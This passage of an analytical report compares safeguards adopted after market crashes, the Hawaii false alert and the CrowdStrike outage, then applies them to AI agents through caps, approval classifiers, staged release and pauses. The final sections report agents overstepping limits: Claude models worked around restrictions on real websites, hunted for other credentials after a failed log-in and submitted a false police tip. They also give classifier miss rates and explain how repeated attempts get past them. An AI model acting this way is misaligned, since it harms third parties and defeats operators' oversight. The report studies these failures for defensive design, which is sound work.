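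Microsoft said in November 2025 that it would set stricter certification requirements for the drivers that remain in the kernel, according to Petri's *Microsoft Announces New Capabilities to Make Windows More Secure and Resilient* (2025). Certification did not prevent the 2024 crash, because the certified driver failed on data that CrowdStrike wrote months after certification.

Microsoft involved its competitors in designing the platform, which Cimpanu interpreted as a way to avoid accusations of favouring Defender. This and Defender's place on the list offer Prince some reassurance. But Microsoft still decides which programs can control the driver, and a preview of Defender on the platform does not show that Microsoft will give up its other kernel code. If Microsoft ever closes the kernel to competitors, that will be fair only if Defender leaves at the same time.

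### Repairing computers that won't start

The CrowdStrike outage was slow to fix because staff often had to repair each machine by hand. Microsoft also built a tool for this problem, called Quick Machine Recovery. When Windows repeatedly fails to start, the computer opens a small separate recovery system, connects to the internet and looks for a fix from Microsoft. It can then repair itself without a technician's visit.

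Microsoft planned to begin public testing of its recovery tool in early 2025. That June, it announced the tool for computers running Windows 11 version 24H2 (Redmond Channel Partner, 2025). In November 2025 it announced better network support for the tool (Petri, *Ignite 2025*, 2025), which matters because many machines that fail to start can't be repaired remotely unless they can get online. Microsoft also began a preview of controls that let a company's administrators approve and schedule fixes. It is unclear how many organisations have set up the tool, which does not seem to have faced an outage on the scale of CrowdStrike's.

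The tool can shorten an outage only after someone has found the fault and written a fix. In July 2024 both steps were quick, and most of the delay came from reaching the machines. A fault that took two days to diagnose would leave machines broken for at least two days. The tool could also spread a mistaken fix, so administrators would be wise to test each fix on a few machines first.

### Milder failures that still reach every machine

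Moving code out of the kernel changes what a bad update does to each computer. It does not change how many computers receive the update:

| Type of fault | Effect on each computer | Likely repair | Reach without staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel driver crashes | Windows stops, perhaps at every restart | Work on each machine, or the recovery tool | Every machine that receives the update |
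| User-mode program crashes | Windows keeps running, perhaps without protection | A corrected file sent over the internet | Every machine that receives the update |
| A rule blocks something essential | Programs fail, or Windows can't start | Withdraw the rule, or use startup recovery | Every machine that receives the update |

If CrowdStrike's fault had crashed only a user-mode program, the roughly 8.5 million affected computers would probably have kept running. CrowdStrike could have sent them a corrected file soon after it withdrew the bad one, and hospitals and airlines might hardly have noticed. But those computers could all have lost some protection at the same time, and a prepared attacker could have exploited that.

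A bad rule could do more harm than a crashed program because the new platform can block programs and changes to files. A security company could mistakenly block part of Windows on all its customers' machines without any code crashing. Microsoft has partly planned for this with recovery mechanisms meant to restore a computer if a rule causes trouble during startup. These work on one computer at a time, after the rule has arrived, so they do not limit how many computers receive it.

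The platform also makes several competing products depend on the same Microsoft driver. One well-tested driver is probably safer than eight separate ones, but a fault in it could affect the customers of all eight companies at once. Microsoft therefore needs to release changes to that driver at least as gradually as it requires its partners to release theirs.

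## Which reforms would have stopped the original errors

Some of the reforms that followed the four failures prevent an error or stop it while it is spreading. Others reduce or undo the harm. The rest only make someone accountable, through a signature, a report or a hearing. The table applies the four questions to the main reforms. A control counts as automatic if it acts without anyone deciding to use it.

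| Job | Reform | Where it acts | Automatic? | Works if nobody knows the cause? | Caps the damage? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt | Credit and capital limits linked to orders | Before release | Yes | Yes | Yes, in money | SEC rule |
| Interrupt | Price, size and duplicate checks | Before release | Yes | Yes | Partly | SEC rule |
| Interrupt | Exchange checks on futures orders | Shared channel | Yes | Yes | Partly | CFTC principles |
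| Interrupt | Price bands and trading pauses | Shared channel | Yes | Yes | Slow sudden price moves, but don't limit quantity | Binding exchange plan |
| Interrupt | Market-wide halts | Shared channel | Yes | Yes | Only at a 20% fall | Exchange rules |
| Interrupt | Second approval of alerts | Before release | No | Only if the second person can see the error | No | FCC recommendation; Hawaii's own rule |
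| Interrupt | Federal control of missile alerts | Origin | No | Covers state errors only | No | Law |
| Interrupt | Certified alert software | Before release | Partly | No | No | Law, but unfinished in 2025 |
| Interrupt | Wider tests of update files | Before release | Yes | No | No | CrowdStrike's practice |
| Interrupt | Staged release | Shared channel | Partly | Yes, if the first machines show the fault | Yes, in machines | Company practice; Microsoft's condition |
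| Soften | Cancelling trades | Reversal | No | Yes | No, moves the loss | Exchange rules |
| Soften | Prepared corrections | Reversal | No | Yes | No, but shorten the harm | Hawaii's practice |
| Soften | Security software outside the kernel | Automatic response | Yes | Yes, for crashes | Per machine, not in number | Optional |
| Soften | Remote repair of Windows | Reversal | Partly | No | No, but shortens the harm | Optional |
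| Answer | Annual review and chief executive's certificate | Outside the path | No | Depends on the review | No | SEC rule |
| Answer | Exchange testing policies and incident reports | Mostly outside the path | No | Partly | No | Regulation SCI |
| Answer | False-alert reports | After the event | No | Yes | No | FCC rules and federal law |
| Answer | Hearings | After the event | No | Yes | No | Not binding |

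Linked capital limits and staged release of updates do best, because both cap the damage even if nobody understands the fault. Their legal standing is very different, though. The SEC can fine a broker that has no capital limit, while Microsoft can only expel a security company that sends an update to everyone at once. Federal rules on public alerts require reports after a mistake but seem to leave approval by a second person optional.

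### Replaying the four errors

The Flash Crash would still have begun, because the fund's small orders would probably have passed any limit on credit or order size, and the futures would have fallen much as they did. But price bands would have limited the falls in individual shares. If a stock with a 10% band reopened at its lower band after every pause, it would need eight pauses, or 40 minutes, before it could trade 60% down, longer than the whole crash and recovery. The bands would therefore have prevented nearly all the trades at a penny and most of the cancellations. The market would still have fallen several per cent, with many pauses, and some funds might have reopened at poor prices, as some did in August 2015.

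The reform most relevant to Knight's error, the market access rule, was already law. If Knight had obeyed it, a firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped the router in under a minute, with a loss of perhaps $7 million. If Knight had again wrongly believed that it complied, the later reforms would have changed little. The price bands might have paused trading in some stocks for a few minutes each, but Knight would still have had to keep most of its trades.

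Staged release would not have prevented Knight's error, because Knight used a form of it. According to the SEC, the firm put the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days from 27 July. But the New York Stock Exchange programme that the code served did not start until 1 August, so the early stages could not test the code, because the servers were not yet doing the new work.

Hawaii's two-person rule would probably have stopped the false alert, because a second person would very likely have known about the drill. If the alert had gone out anyway, staff could have sent a prepared correction in perhaps five or ten minutes instead of 38. The two-person rule does not bind the federal officials who now have the main authority over missile alerts.

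CrowdStrike's tests would now catch the file that caused the outage. A different fault that passed the tests would still crash the first machines to receive the update. That would be about 85,000 machines if the first stage covered 1% of them and CrowdStrike waited long enough before starting the next stage. Staff might have to repair many of them by hand, because CrowdStrike does not expect to offer its product for Microsoft's new platform until early 2027.

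Reforms that reduce harm help most when an error is interrupted late. If CrowdStrike's software ran outside the kernel, the same fault might leave those 85,000 computers running, with weaker protection for a few hours.

### Whether certificates and reports keep the other controls working

No certificate, report or hearing would have stopped any of the four errors. The best argument for them is that other controls weaken over time. A limit on orders can lose a firm business every week and may be needed only once in ten years, so staff have a constant reason to loosen it, and outsiders can't see when they do. Citigroup left one control loosened for two years. Merrill Lynch cut its highest limits by 99.8% only after the SEC began asking about them.

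Reports can also spread knowledge between firms. HKS Student Policy Review's *Preventing Crashes* draws on aviation to argue that incident reports could reveal why software installations go wrong. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in 1996, the US aviation regulator concluded that airline operations were too complex for its staff to reliably find every systemic flaw. It now expects airlines to analyse data from their daily operations and deal with the risks they find.

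Some evidence suggests that a rule of this kind can change a firm from within. A 2013 German law required trading firms to label their algorithms so that regulators could trace a trading decision to the algorithm behind it. The labels didn't block any orders, but the researcher Nathan Coombs found that the law gave compliance officers more power inside their firms (cited in Min and Borch, 2022, *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*). Coombs acknowledged that the regulators he interviewed might have viewed their own work too favorably.

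The argument holds up poorly in Knight's case. Knight's chief executive signed the certificate in March 2012 after hearing from staff that they were still revising the written description of the firm's controls. Employees disagreed about whether some of the review procedures required them to judge the controls or only to confirm that controls existed. A compliance analyst was supposed to check the reviews twice a year. Despite these procedures, nobody asked what would stop the router. Yet one of Knight's trading groups already had software that automatically shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a limit, which could have served as a model for the missing control.

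Publicity about Knight's defective certificate did not bring every other firm into compliance, either. The SEC published its findings on the certificate in October 2013 and later found that Merrill had broken the certification requirement in both 2013 and 2014.

Citigroup's internal auditors found weaknesses in June 2018, when they tested 19 controls on the business that would make the mistaken trade four years later. They judged all 19 to be operating effectively but four to be badly designed, and rated the controls 79% effective overall, according to the PRA. The firm had corrected most of the problems its reviewers identified before the end of May 2022, but its London desk still had no hard limit on the total value of a basket when the error occurred. It had also tested its systems one at a time and never followed a trade through all of them. Knight's error came from a similar gap, because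 one system registered that the orders had been filled and the next did not.

Reviewers would have a better chance of finding such gaps if they started from a hypothetical disaster, which Knight's reviewers did not do. In 2018 the London trading firm Tyler Capital hired a law firm to help it simulate a catastrophic failure of its trading system, followed by a mock legal case. Min and Borch report that staff had to relax some controls before the system could fail badly enough, and that the firm strengthened its monitoring afterwards. Tyler Capital agreed to be named and had an interest in looking careful, so this is weak evidence that the exercise prevents losses.

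Accountability can protect an existing control, such as Merrill's lower limits, but it is much less reliable at revealing that a control is missing. Knight had no working firm-wide limit for its certificate to protect.

### Whether reforms only prevent the last accident

Knight's response to its earlier error supports the common complaint that reformers prepare for the last accident. After trading on test data in October 2011, Knight restricted the system responsible to market hours and made it stop quoting once a trade went through. These repairs did not guard against even very similar mistakes, because Knight still had no way to test whether its systems were relying on out-of-date data.

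After Citigroup mishandled a client's large order in 2018, it made its software check orders against each exchange's size limit and required senior approval for orders with no price limit. Neither change addressed the total value of a basket, and the 2022 error began in the same order-entry software.

The complaint is fair about repairs aimed at a particular cause, but weaker against controls that limit a quantity, because these can stop mistakes their designers did not foresee. The SEC proposed the market access rule mainly because customers were sending unchecked orders, yet a capital limit that complied with the rule would have stopped Knight's own faulty router. Citigroup's hard limits on single orders cancelled $248 billion of a basket that a trader had created by typing a number in the wrong field.

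### Safeguards that cause new failures

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that each part's output feeds straight into the next, leaving little time to step in. He thought extra safeguards might not help, because they add parts that can fail or interact.

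Min and Borch, who drew on 189 interviews with people in the financial industry, think automated markets fit this description. During the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange's direct price feeds ran about 0.008 seconds late on average, but its data for the public feed was more than 20 seconds late for several stocks. Many firms' software compared the two feeds and stopped trading when they didn't match. Each firm was prudent to stop, but together they took buyers out of a falling market. Regulators did not consider these pauses a dominant cause of the crash, though later researchers gave them more weight.

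Other safeguards have since caused problems. The New York Stock Exchange's backup system led it to skip its opening auctions in 2023, and faulty price bands halted about 40 healthy stocks in 2024.

Backups are a particular problem because they can fail along with the main system. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains that engineers usually multiply the chances of failure, so two parts that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing are given a 1 in 100 million chance of failing together. This is correct only if the failures are independent. In 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance computer shut down because it couldn't handle a number that was too large, and its backup shut down for the same reason.

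The same arithmetic applies to a second approver. Suppose that each of two officers would wrongly approve one bad alert in 100:

- If their mistakes are independent, both approve 1 in 10,000.
- If whatever fools the first officer also fools the second one time in ten, both approve 1 in 1,000.

The second officer still removes 90% of the errors in the worse case, though that is far less than the simple calculation predicts. The benefit can also be lost in other ways. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards at a secure site can make it less safe, because one flaw may defeat them all, each may leave the work to the others, and managers may take more risks. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of these three effects. But as Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Sagan's argument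 shows that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no real benefit.

Perrow's theory has serious weaknesses as a guide to reform. Hopkins objected in *The limits of normal accident theory* that it applies to very few accidents, has poorly defined terms and is wrong in some important respects. The theory is also hard to disprove, because a long period without an accident does not rule one out tomorrow. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* examines this difficulty.

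Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, pointed out that airliners rarely have accidents, although Perrow classed them as complex and tightly coupled. They agreed with him that backups have limits but argued that engineers have better methods, some of which simplify a system. Engineers can remove a hazard, separate the parts, or add an interlock, which blocks an action while conditions are unsafe. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake.

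This distinction helps compare the reforms. Staged release and trading pauses put time between steps that software would otherwise take at once. A linked capital limit works as an interlock. A second approver and a backup trading system are extra copies of something that already exists, so there is more reason to doubt them. Price bands can still fail, as the 2024 failure showed, but the distinction explains why adding another check of the same kind may achieve so little.

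A halt must also leave the system in a safe state. Leveson and colleagues note that even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can call off a landing, because the aircraft can almost always fly round and try again. Halting a routine software update is usually just as safe. Halting one firm's trading may protect that firm but make the market worse, as firms' pauses did during the Flash Crash. CME's five-second pause avoided this problem because it halted all trading in the contract at once.

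Min and Borch suggest that regulators might require market makers, the firms that exchanges reward for standing ready to buy and sell, to stay in turbulent markets. The London Stock Exchange's standard agreement for derivatives requires them to be present for only half of a normal trading day. But a firm sometimes has good reason to leave. In February 2017, a ship's anchor cut both Atlantic cables that Tyler Capital relied on to monitor its trading, although the network provider had deliberately laid them far apart. The trading system was still working normally, but Tyler's staff could no longer watch it closely enough, and they took almost 30 minutes to decide to switch it off.

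## Limits, approvals and staged release for AI agents

An AI agent is built around a model that writes requests, such as "refund order 4417". An ordinary program, often called a harness, passes each request to a payment service, a mail server or a database, along with a credential that the service accepts. The model can move money or delete a file only through such a program. A builder can therefore use either the harness or the receiving service as a gateway that checks requests.

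If a company runs hundreds of copies of one agent, a mistaken sentence in their shared instructions can produce the same error in every copy, with no further decision by the person who wrote it. In December 2025, FINRA warned brokers that agents may act beyond what their users intended, and suggested that firms consider human oversight and limits on what agents can do.

### Limits on amount and rate

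The capital limit in the market access rule carries over to agents almost unchanged. Suppose a customer service agent misreads a policy and wrongly issues five $80 refunds a second, and staff notice after ten minutes:

- Loss without a cap: 5 × $80 × 600 seconds = $240,000
- Refunds under a cap of $5,000 an hour: $5,000 ÷ $80 = 62 (rounded down), costing $4,960
- Time until the cap stops the agent: 62 ÷ 5 ≈ 12 seconds

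A limit on the size of each refund would not have helped, because $80 is an ordinary refund. The hourly cap resets every hour, so if nobody noticed the problem during a 12-hour night, the agent would pay out $59,520. The shop therefore also needs a daily cap, or an hourly cap that stops all refunds once it is reached until a person allows them again. The cap also has to apply to the combined total for all copies of the agent, because twenty copies with $5,000 each could pay out more than $99,000 in an hour.

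Writing a limit into the agent's instructions is the simplest way to set one, but also the weakest. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a proposal for limiting the resources agents use, treats such instructions as best effort because agents may ignore or exceed them. In its design, the harness enforces hard limits from outside the model. After each action, it checks the action count or the time, and halts the agent at the limit. A spending limit is safer still if the payment service enforces it, because it then holds even if the harness has a bug.

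*Concordat* (2026) describes two such bugs in software that makes an agent give up part of its own budget when it hands work to a second agent, so that the two can't spend the same money twice. In one early version, an agent could increase its budget by handing over a negative amount. The same version let agents keep running after they had used up their dollar budget. The developers fixed both bugs in the next version.

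*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending, taken from public bug reports on 21 agent-building tools. Khan searched only for overruns, so the cases show some of the ways they happen but not how common they are. In one recurring pattern, two helper agents check a shared budget of $1,000 at the same moment, both find the full amount, and each spends $800. When Khan reproduced this fault, a simple shared counter overspent in all 30 trials, while one that made each helper wait its turn never overspent. For a single agent, a four-line counter was enough.

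The amount of a refund is known in advance, but the cost of running the model is not certain until it has finished answering. Khan's software therefore sets aside an estimate before each request, by default four to six times the real cost. The SEC made brokers count orders when they send them for a similar reason, since a limit applied only after the final amount is known comes too late. However, a cautious estimate can stop an agent that is still within its budget.

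Some designs add warnings before the limit. *SPOQ* (2026), a paper on teams of agents that write software, describes a trial in which a runaway agent used about $15 of computing before anyone noticed. It proposes warning at 80% of a budget, slowing the agent at 90% and halting it at 100%. Warnings suit gradual overspending, but in the refund example the total would go from 90% to 100% of the cap in little more than a second, so only the halt would matter.

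*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company's gateway with a similar scheme. Its spending rules are on by default so that no one has to remember to enable them, but a separate setting controls whether an enabled rule can block anything. Administrators need to check both settings to avoid repeating Knight's mistake of having a $2 million limit that was not connected to anything.

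#### Actions without a price

The most serious objection to caps is that much of what agents do has no price, and there is no common unit for a deleted file and an e-mail. A builder doesn't need one, because each kind of action can have its own cap. *RATION* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents' access to tools, limits either the number of times an agent uses a tool or the running total of some quantity in its requests:

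| Action | What a cap could count | What it would still let through |
|---|---|---|
| Sending e-mail | Recipients per day | One damaging message to one person |
| Deleting files | Files per hour | One irreplaceable file |
| Changing settings | Machines affected | A change to one essential machine |
| Submitting web forms | Forms per site | One false report |

A numerical cap of this kind can stop serious errors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that one of its own agents tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units that run programs in its computing clusters. An automatic reviewer stopped the command. A cap of 50 pods an hour would also have stopped it, without any reviewer having to judge whether the command made sense.

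Someone still has to choose the limits. *RATION* instructs a model to extract only those stated in the user's request. This avoids needless obstacles, but few people asking for help with refunds will think to mention a maximum, so the shop has to supply a default, preferably based on its normal activity. If its refunds usually total $300 an hour, a cap of $5,000 is too loose, much as Merrill's limits were.

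Caps do little when a single action causes all the harm. Hawaii's officer sent only one alert.

### Approval of irreversible actions

A two-person rule for agents means the harness holds certain actions until someone else approves them. Under *Concordat*, for example, the agent can ask for approval but can't grant it.

The person using an agent is usually the one asked to approve its actions, and people approve almost everything. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic later put the figure at 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

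A controlled test gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. A classifier model that judges each action before it runs blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

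The testers had none of their own work at risk, and Anthropic published the results to support its decision to let the classifier replace most of these requests. Developers protecting their own projects might catch more dangerous commands, but even if they caught three times as many as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

Anthropic's counts also show how little these testers would have added to the classifier:

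- Commands the classifier missed: 116
- Of those, commands the testers refused: 6
- Commands that both missed: 110 of 1,053, or about 10%

Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The best reply to this objection is to ask people less often, and only about decisions worth their attention. When Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time. Those users have evidently read the plan, though some may just prefer another approach. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the classifier check his coding and reviews actions himself only when the work touches other teams.

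#### How much a second reviewer adds

Two reviewers of an agent's actions may make the same mistakes, just as two officers checking an emergency alert may. If each reviewer misses 1 error in 100 and the other also misses half of those, as may happen when a model is checked by a similar model, both miss about 1 error in 200. That is 50 times the 1 in 10,000 expected if their mistakes were independent.

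Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for cases between these two. For reviewers who are equally accurate, it becomes:

Share both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the share of errors each reviewer misses. The correlation r is 0 when their mistakes are independent and 1 when they always make the same ones. With m at 1%:

| Correlation between mistakes | Errors both reviewers miss |
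|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | About 1 in 920 |
| 0.25 | About 1 in 390 |
| 0.5 | About 1 in 200 |

Even a weak correlation between reviewers' errors removes most of the expected benefit. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge the same factual claims and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between the models' errors. Those models were wrong much more often than 1 time in 100, so the table is only a rough guide to how good reviewers would perform.

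Builders often try to avoid shared mistakes by choosing a reviewer from a different family of models. In one set of tests, based on the models' internal activity instead of their answers, this lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activity. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as the difference between them, so it makes little sense to accept a noticeably worse reviewer for variety.

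The problem may also grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models shared more of their mistakes, as did models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar trend as models became more capable. But better models also make fewer mistakes, so two of them may still be safer than two weak ones. Gorbett and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Kohli, in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

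Builders can ask each reviewer about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. This reveals some shared mistakes even if the builders don't know the right answers. If two reviewers both agree that a refund is within policy, and both also agree that it is outside policy, they share at least one mistake. The method can't catch mistakes when a reviewer's two answers are consistent with each other but wrong.

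#### Giving the reviewer different information

The second reviewer helps more if it doesn't rely on the agent's account. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool results, the classifier was worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

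The classifier still missed 17% of 52 real actions of this kind, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to tidy up some code, for instance, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's history.

For refunds, checking the shop's records would be more reliable than getting another opinion. If the records show that the customer never paid or has already received a refund, the software can refuse the request. Knight lacked a similar check, which would have compared the shares customers had ordered with the shares the router had traded.

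### Staged release of new versions and instructions

An agent's behaviour can change when its builder installs a new model, adds a tool or edits its instructions, so builders should release all three kinds of change in stages. One wrong sentence about refunds in the instructions could cause the entire $240,000 loss, even though editing them looks the least risky of the three, just as CrowdStrike's data files looked less risky than new code.

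Agents also make mistakes that occur only occasionally, and a small trial can miss these. Suppose new instructions cause a serious error in 1 conversation in 1,000:

- Chance that 1,000 trial conversations include no such error: 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%
- Chance that 3,000 include none: 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The builder can wait for more conversations before widening the release, but can't rule out even rarer errors or errors that depend on a situation the trial never included. The caps therefore have to stay in force after the release is complete.

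Anthropic released its automatic reviewer for Claude Code in stages. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), customers on one plan could try it from 24 March, and everyone could use it from 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on three plans, while large organisations had more time to prepare. AI companies have also begun to release some new models in stages. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were offering models to selected partners first.

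Testing before the first stage can also do harm if the test can reach real people. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, claiming it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The FCC's advice after Hawaii's drill, to practise in a closed system, applies equally to agents, which can be tested on copies of websites that don't send submissions to real recipients.

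### Automatic pauses, and who may restart

A pause triggered by unusual activity can stop an agent sooner than a cap. If the shop normally issues two refunds a minute, its software could pause the agent after ten refunds within a minute. The faulty agent would issue ten in two seconds, costing the shop $800 instead of $4,960. But an agent that wrongly issued six refunds a minute would never trigger the pause, just as a share price that falls steadily never reaches its band. The cap would stop that agent after a little over ten minutes.

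Some model suppliers already react to sudden increases in use. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on AI models in use, Anthropic can refuse requests when a customer's use rises sharply, even below the ordinary limit. This restricts how often an agent calls the model, but not what the agent does afterwards. One answer from the model can start a program that issues thousands of refunds, so a shop using an agent needs its own trigger for sudden increases in refunds.

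Repeated blocks are another useful sign. Claude Code stops and returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If no user is present, the program ends. False alarms should rarely cause this, because the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000. At that rate, if errors were independent, three harmless actions in a row would all be blocked about once in 16 million sets of three. But an agent may retry the same harmless action, so three false blocks in a row will be more frequent than that.

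Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter pause that the company uses in its own tests. When a classifier detects that a model is trying to escape the test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

A paused agent should not be able to restart itself. The person waiting for its work is a poor choice to approve the restart alone, because that person has the most to gain from treating the pause as a false alarm. An agent's owner could require a second person's approval, as the New York Stock Exchange now does for failed checks.

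A restart should also depend on meeting a condition, not only on time passing. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that in October 2026 Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring reliably caught unintended actions. Anthropic set that condition itself and will also judge whether it has been met.

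Staff need to clear any waiting requests before restarting the agent. If the $5,000 cap held the other 2,938 refunds in a queue, the agent would resume paying them at the start of the next hour. Stale data caused a similar problem when the New York Stock Exchange restarted its main system in 2023.

Pausing an agent halfway through a task can do harm, for example if it has taken money from one account but not yet added it to another. The harness should finish or reverse the current step before it stops the agent, and it can usually let the agent keep reading information. If one trigger pauses every copy of an agent, customers may have nobody to deal with, so the shop needs staff or a simpler program to take over.

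### Delays and undo periods

Exchanges can cancel some trades afterward, but an agent's builder can often delay an action so that staff can stop it before it takes effect. If the shop waited 15 minutes before paying each refund, staff who noticed the fault after ten minutes could cancel all 3,000 and lose nothing. With a five-minute delay, they could cancel only the refunds from the last five minutes, and the shop would still lose $120,000. As with staged release, the delay has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the fault.

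The objection is that delay defeats the purpose of a fast agent. A customer may hardly notice another 15 minutes before a refund, but an agent that responds to a cyberattack can't wait that long. The reply is to match the delay to how hard the action is to reverse. When Anthropic graded the harm in past Claude Code sessions, it used a scale from 0 to 10 that could also help a builder choose controls:

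| Example on Anthropic's scale | Score | A suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a temporary file | 0 | No delay |
| Deleting records from a live database | 7 | A delay, a backup and approval |
| Leaking a company's entire source code | 10 | A hard limit |

Claude Code already works partly in this way. Its classifier doesn't review changes to files inside the user's project, because developers normally use version control and can restore earlier versions. But the classifier is designed never to approve sending secrets or private code outside. A user who wants to do that has to turn off automatic review or run the command personally.

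An undo period is useful only if the agent can't destroy the means of undoing. In one incident in Anthropic's internal log, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted shared branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. An agent with permission to delete both a database and its backups could make a recoverable mistake permanent, so the backups need a separate credential.

Someone also has to find the mistake and know whom to tell. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted it. No reasonable delay or undo period would last that long. A daily review of every form that agents sent to outside websites might have revealed the tip by the next morning.

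Even a quick reversal may not undo everything. A recipient may already have read an e-mail, and a customer may have spent a mistaken refund. Firms that traded with an erring broker had the same problem when exchanges cancelled one side of a hedge and left the other in place.

### When an agent works around a limit

Most of the limits in this report were designed for accidents. Unlike a faulty trading router, an AI agent stopped by a limit sometimes looks for another way to finish its task.

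Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls "persistence". The company judged the effects minimal. As Rijo pointed out, it didn't give the number of incidents or how many records it had reviewed, so outsiders can't work out how often this happens.

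More serious cases occurred when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off, so this rate can't be applied to a customer service agent.

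After other incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Claude had tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and had been willing to take harmful actions while narrowly focused on completing a task. An instruction to be careful on real systems is weak protection against the first problem, because an agent that mistakes a real system for a test may not think the instruction applies. The confirmation prompt in Hawaii failed for the same reason, since the employee who sent the alert had already misjudged whether the situation was real.

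A hard cap applies regardless of what the agent believes or why it acts, but only to the routes it covers, just as the pause in Accenture's shares applied on only one exchange. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, an agent whose log-in failed began searching for other credentials. A $5,000 cap on one payment credential does little if the agent can find an uncapped one or change the cap.

Checks that depend on judgement get weaker when an agent keeps trying. If a classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is:

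1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%

The real figure may be lower, because a classifier that blocks one attempt will often block a similar one. It could be higher if the agent changes its approach each time.

This creates a difficulty for Claude Code's design, which gives a blocked agent the reason and instructs it to find a safer way without circumventing the restriction. That keeps one false alarm from ending a long task, but it relies on the agent to tell a safer method from a workaround, and agents failed to do that in many of the October cases. For irreversible actions, it is probably better for the agent to stop at the first block and ask a person.

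Anthropic is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and said its new monitoring blocked every case it had described. That test is necessary but easy, since the company already knew what those cases looked like. Anthropic had set a harder test for the classifier in Claude Code, with help from the safety company Apollo Research. Apollo gave Anthropic one set of simulated attacks to learn from and kept another secret. On the secret set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%.

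## Who could require these controls of AI agents

Regulators could enforce the market and alert reforms because orders and alerts had to pass through a gateway, and a public body had power over the gateway's users. An order reaches a US stock exchange only through a registered broker, and the SEC and FINRA can fine that broker. A state's alert reaches phones only through FEMA's IPAWS system, and FEMA can refuse access to an office that doesn't meet its conditions, though it has been slow to do so. CrowdStrike's updates went straight to customers' computers, and nobody had even that much power over them.

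Most AI agents are closer to CrowdStrike's position. One agent can send an e-mail, pay a supplier and edit a database through three unrelated services, and no single body oversees all three. Share trading is an exception because an agent's orders must still go through a broker.

### Agents that trade shares

Several brokers began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts in 2026. Public started on 31 March and Robinhood on 27 May, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* (Chmiel, 2026) cites an industry analysis that found at least ten brokers and software vendors had made such connections in the first half of the year.

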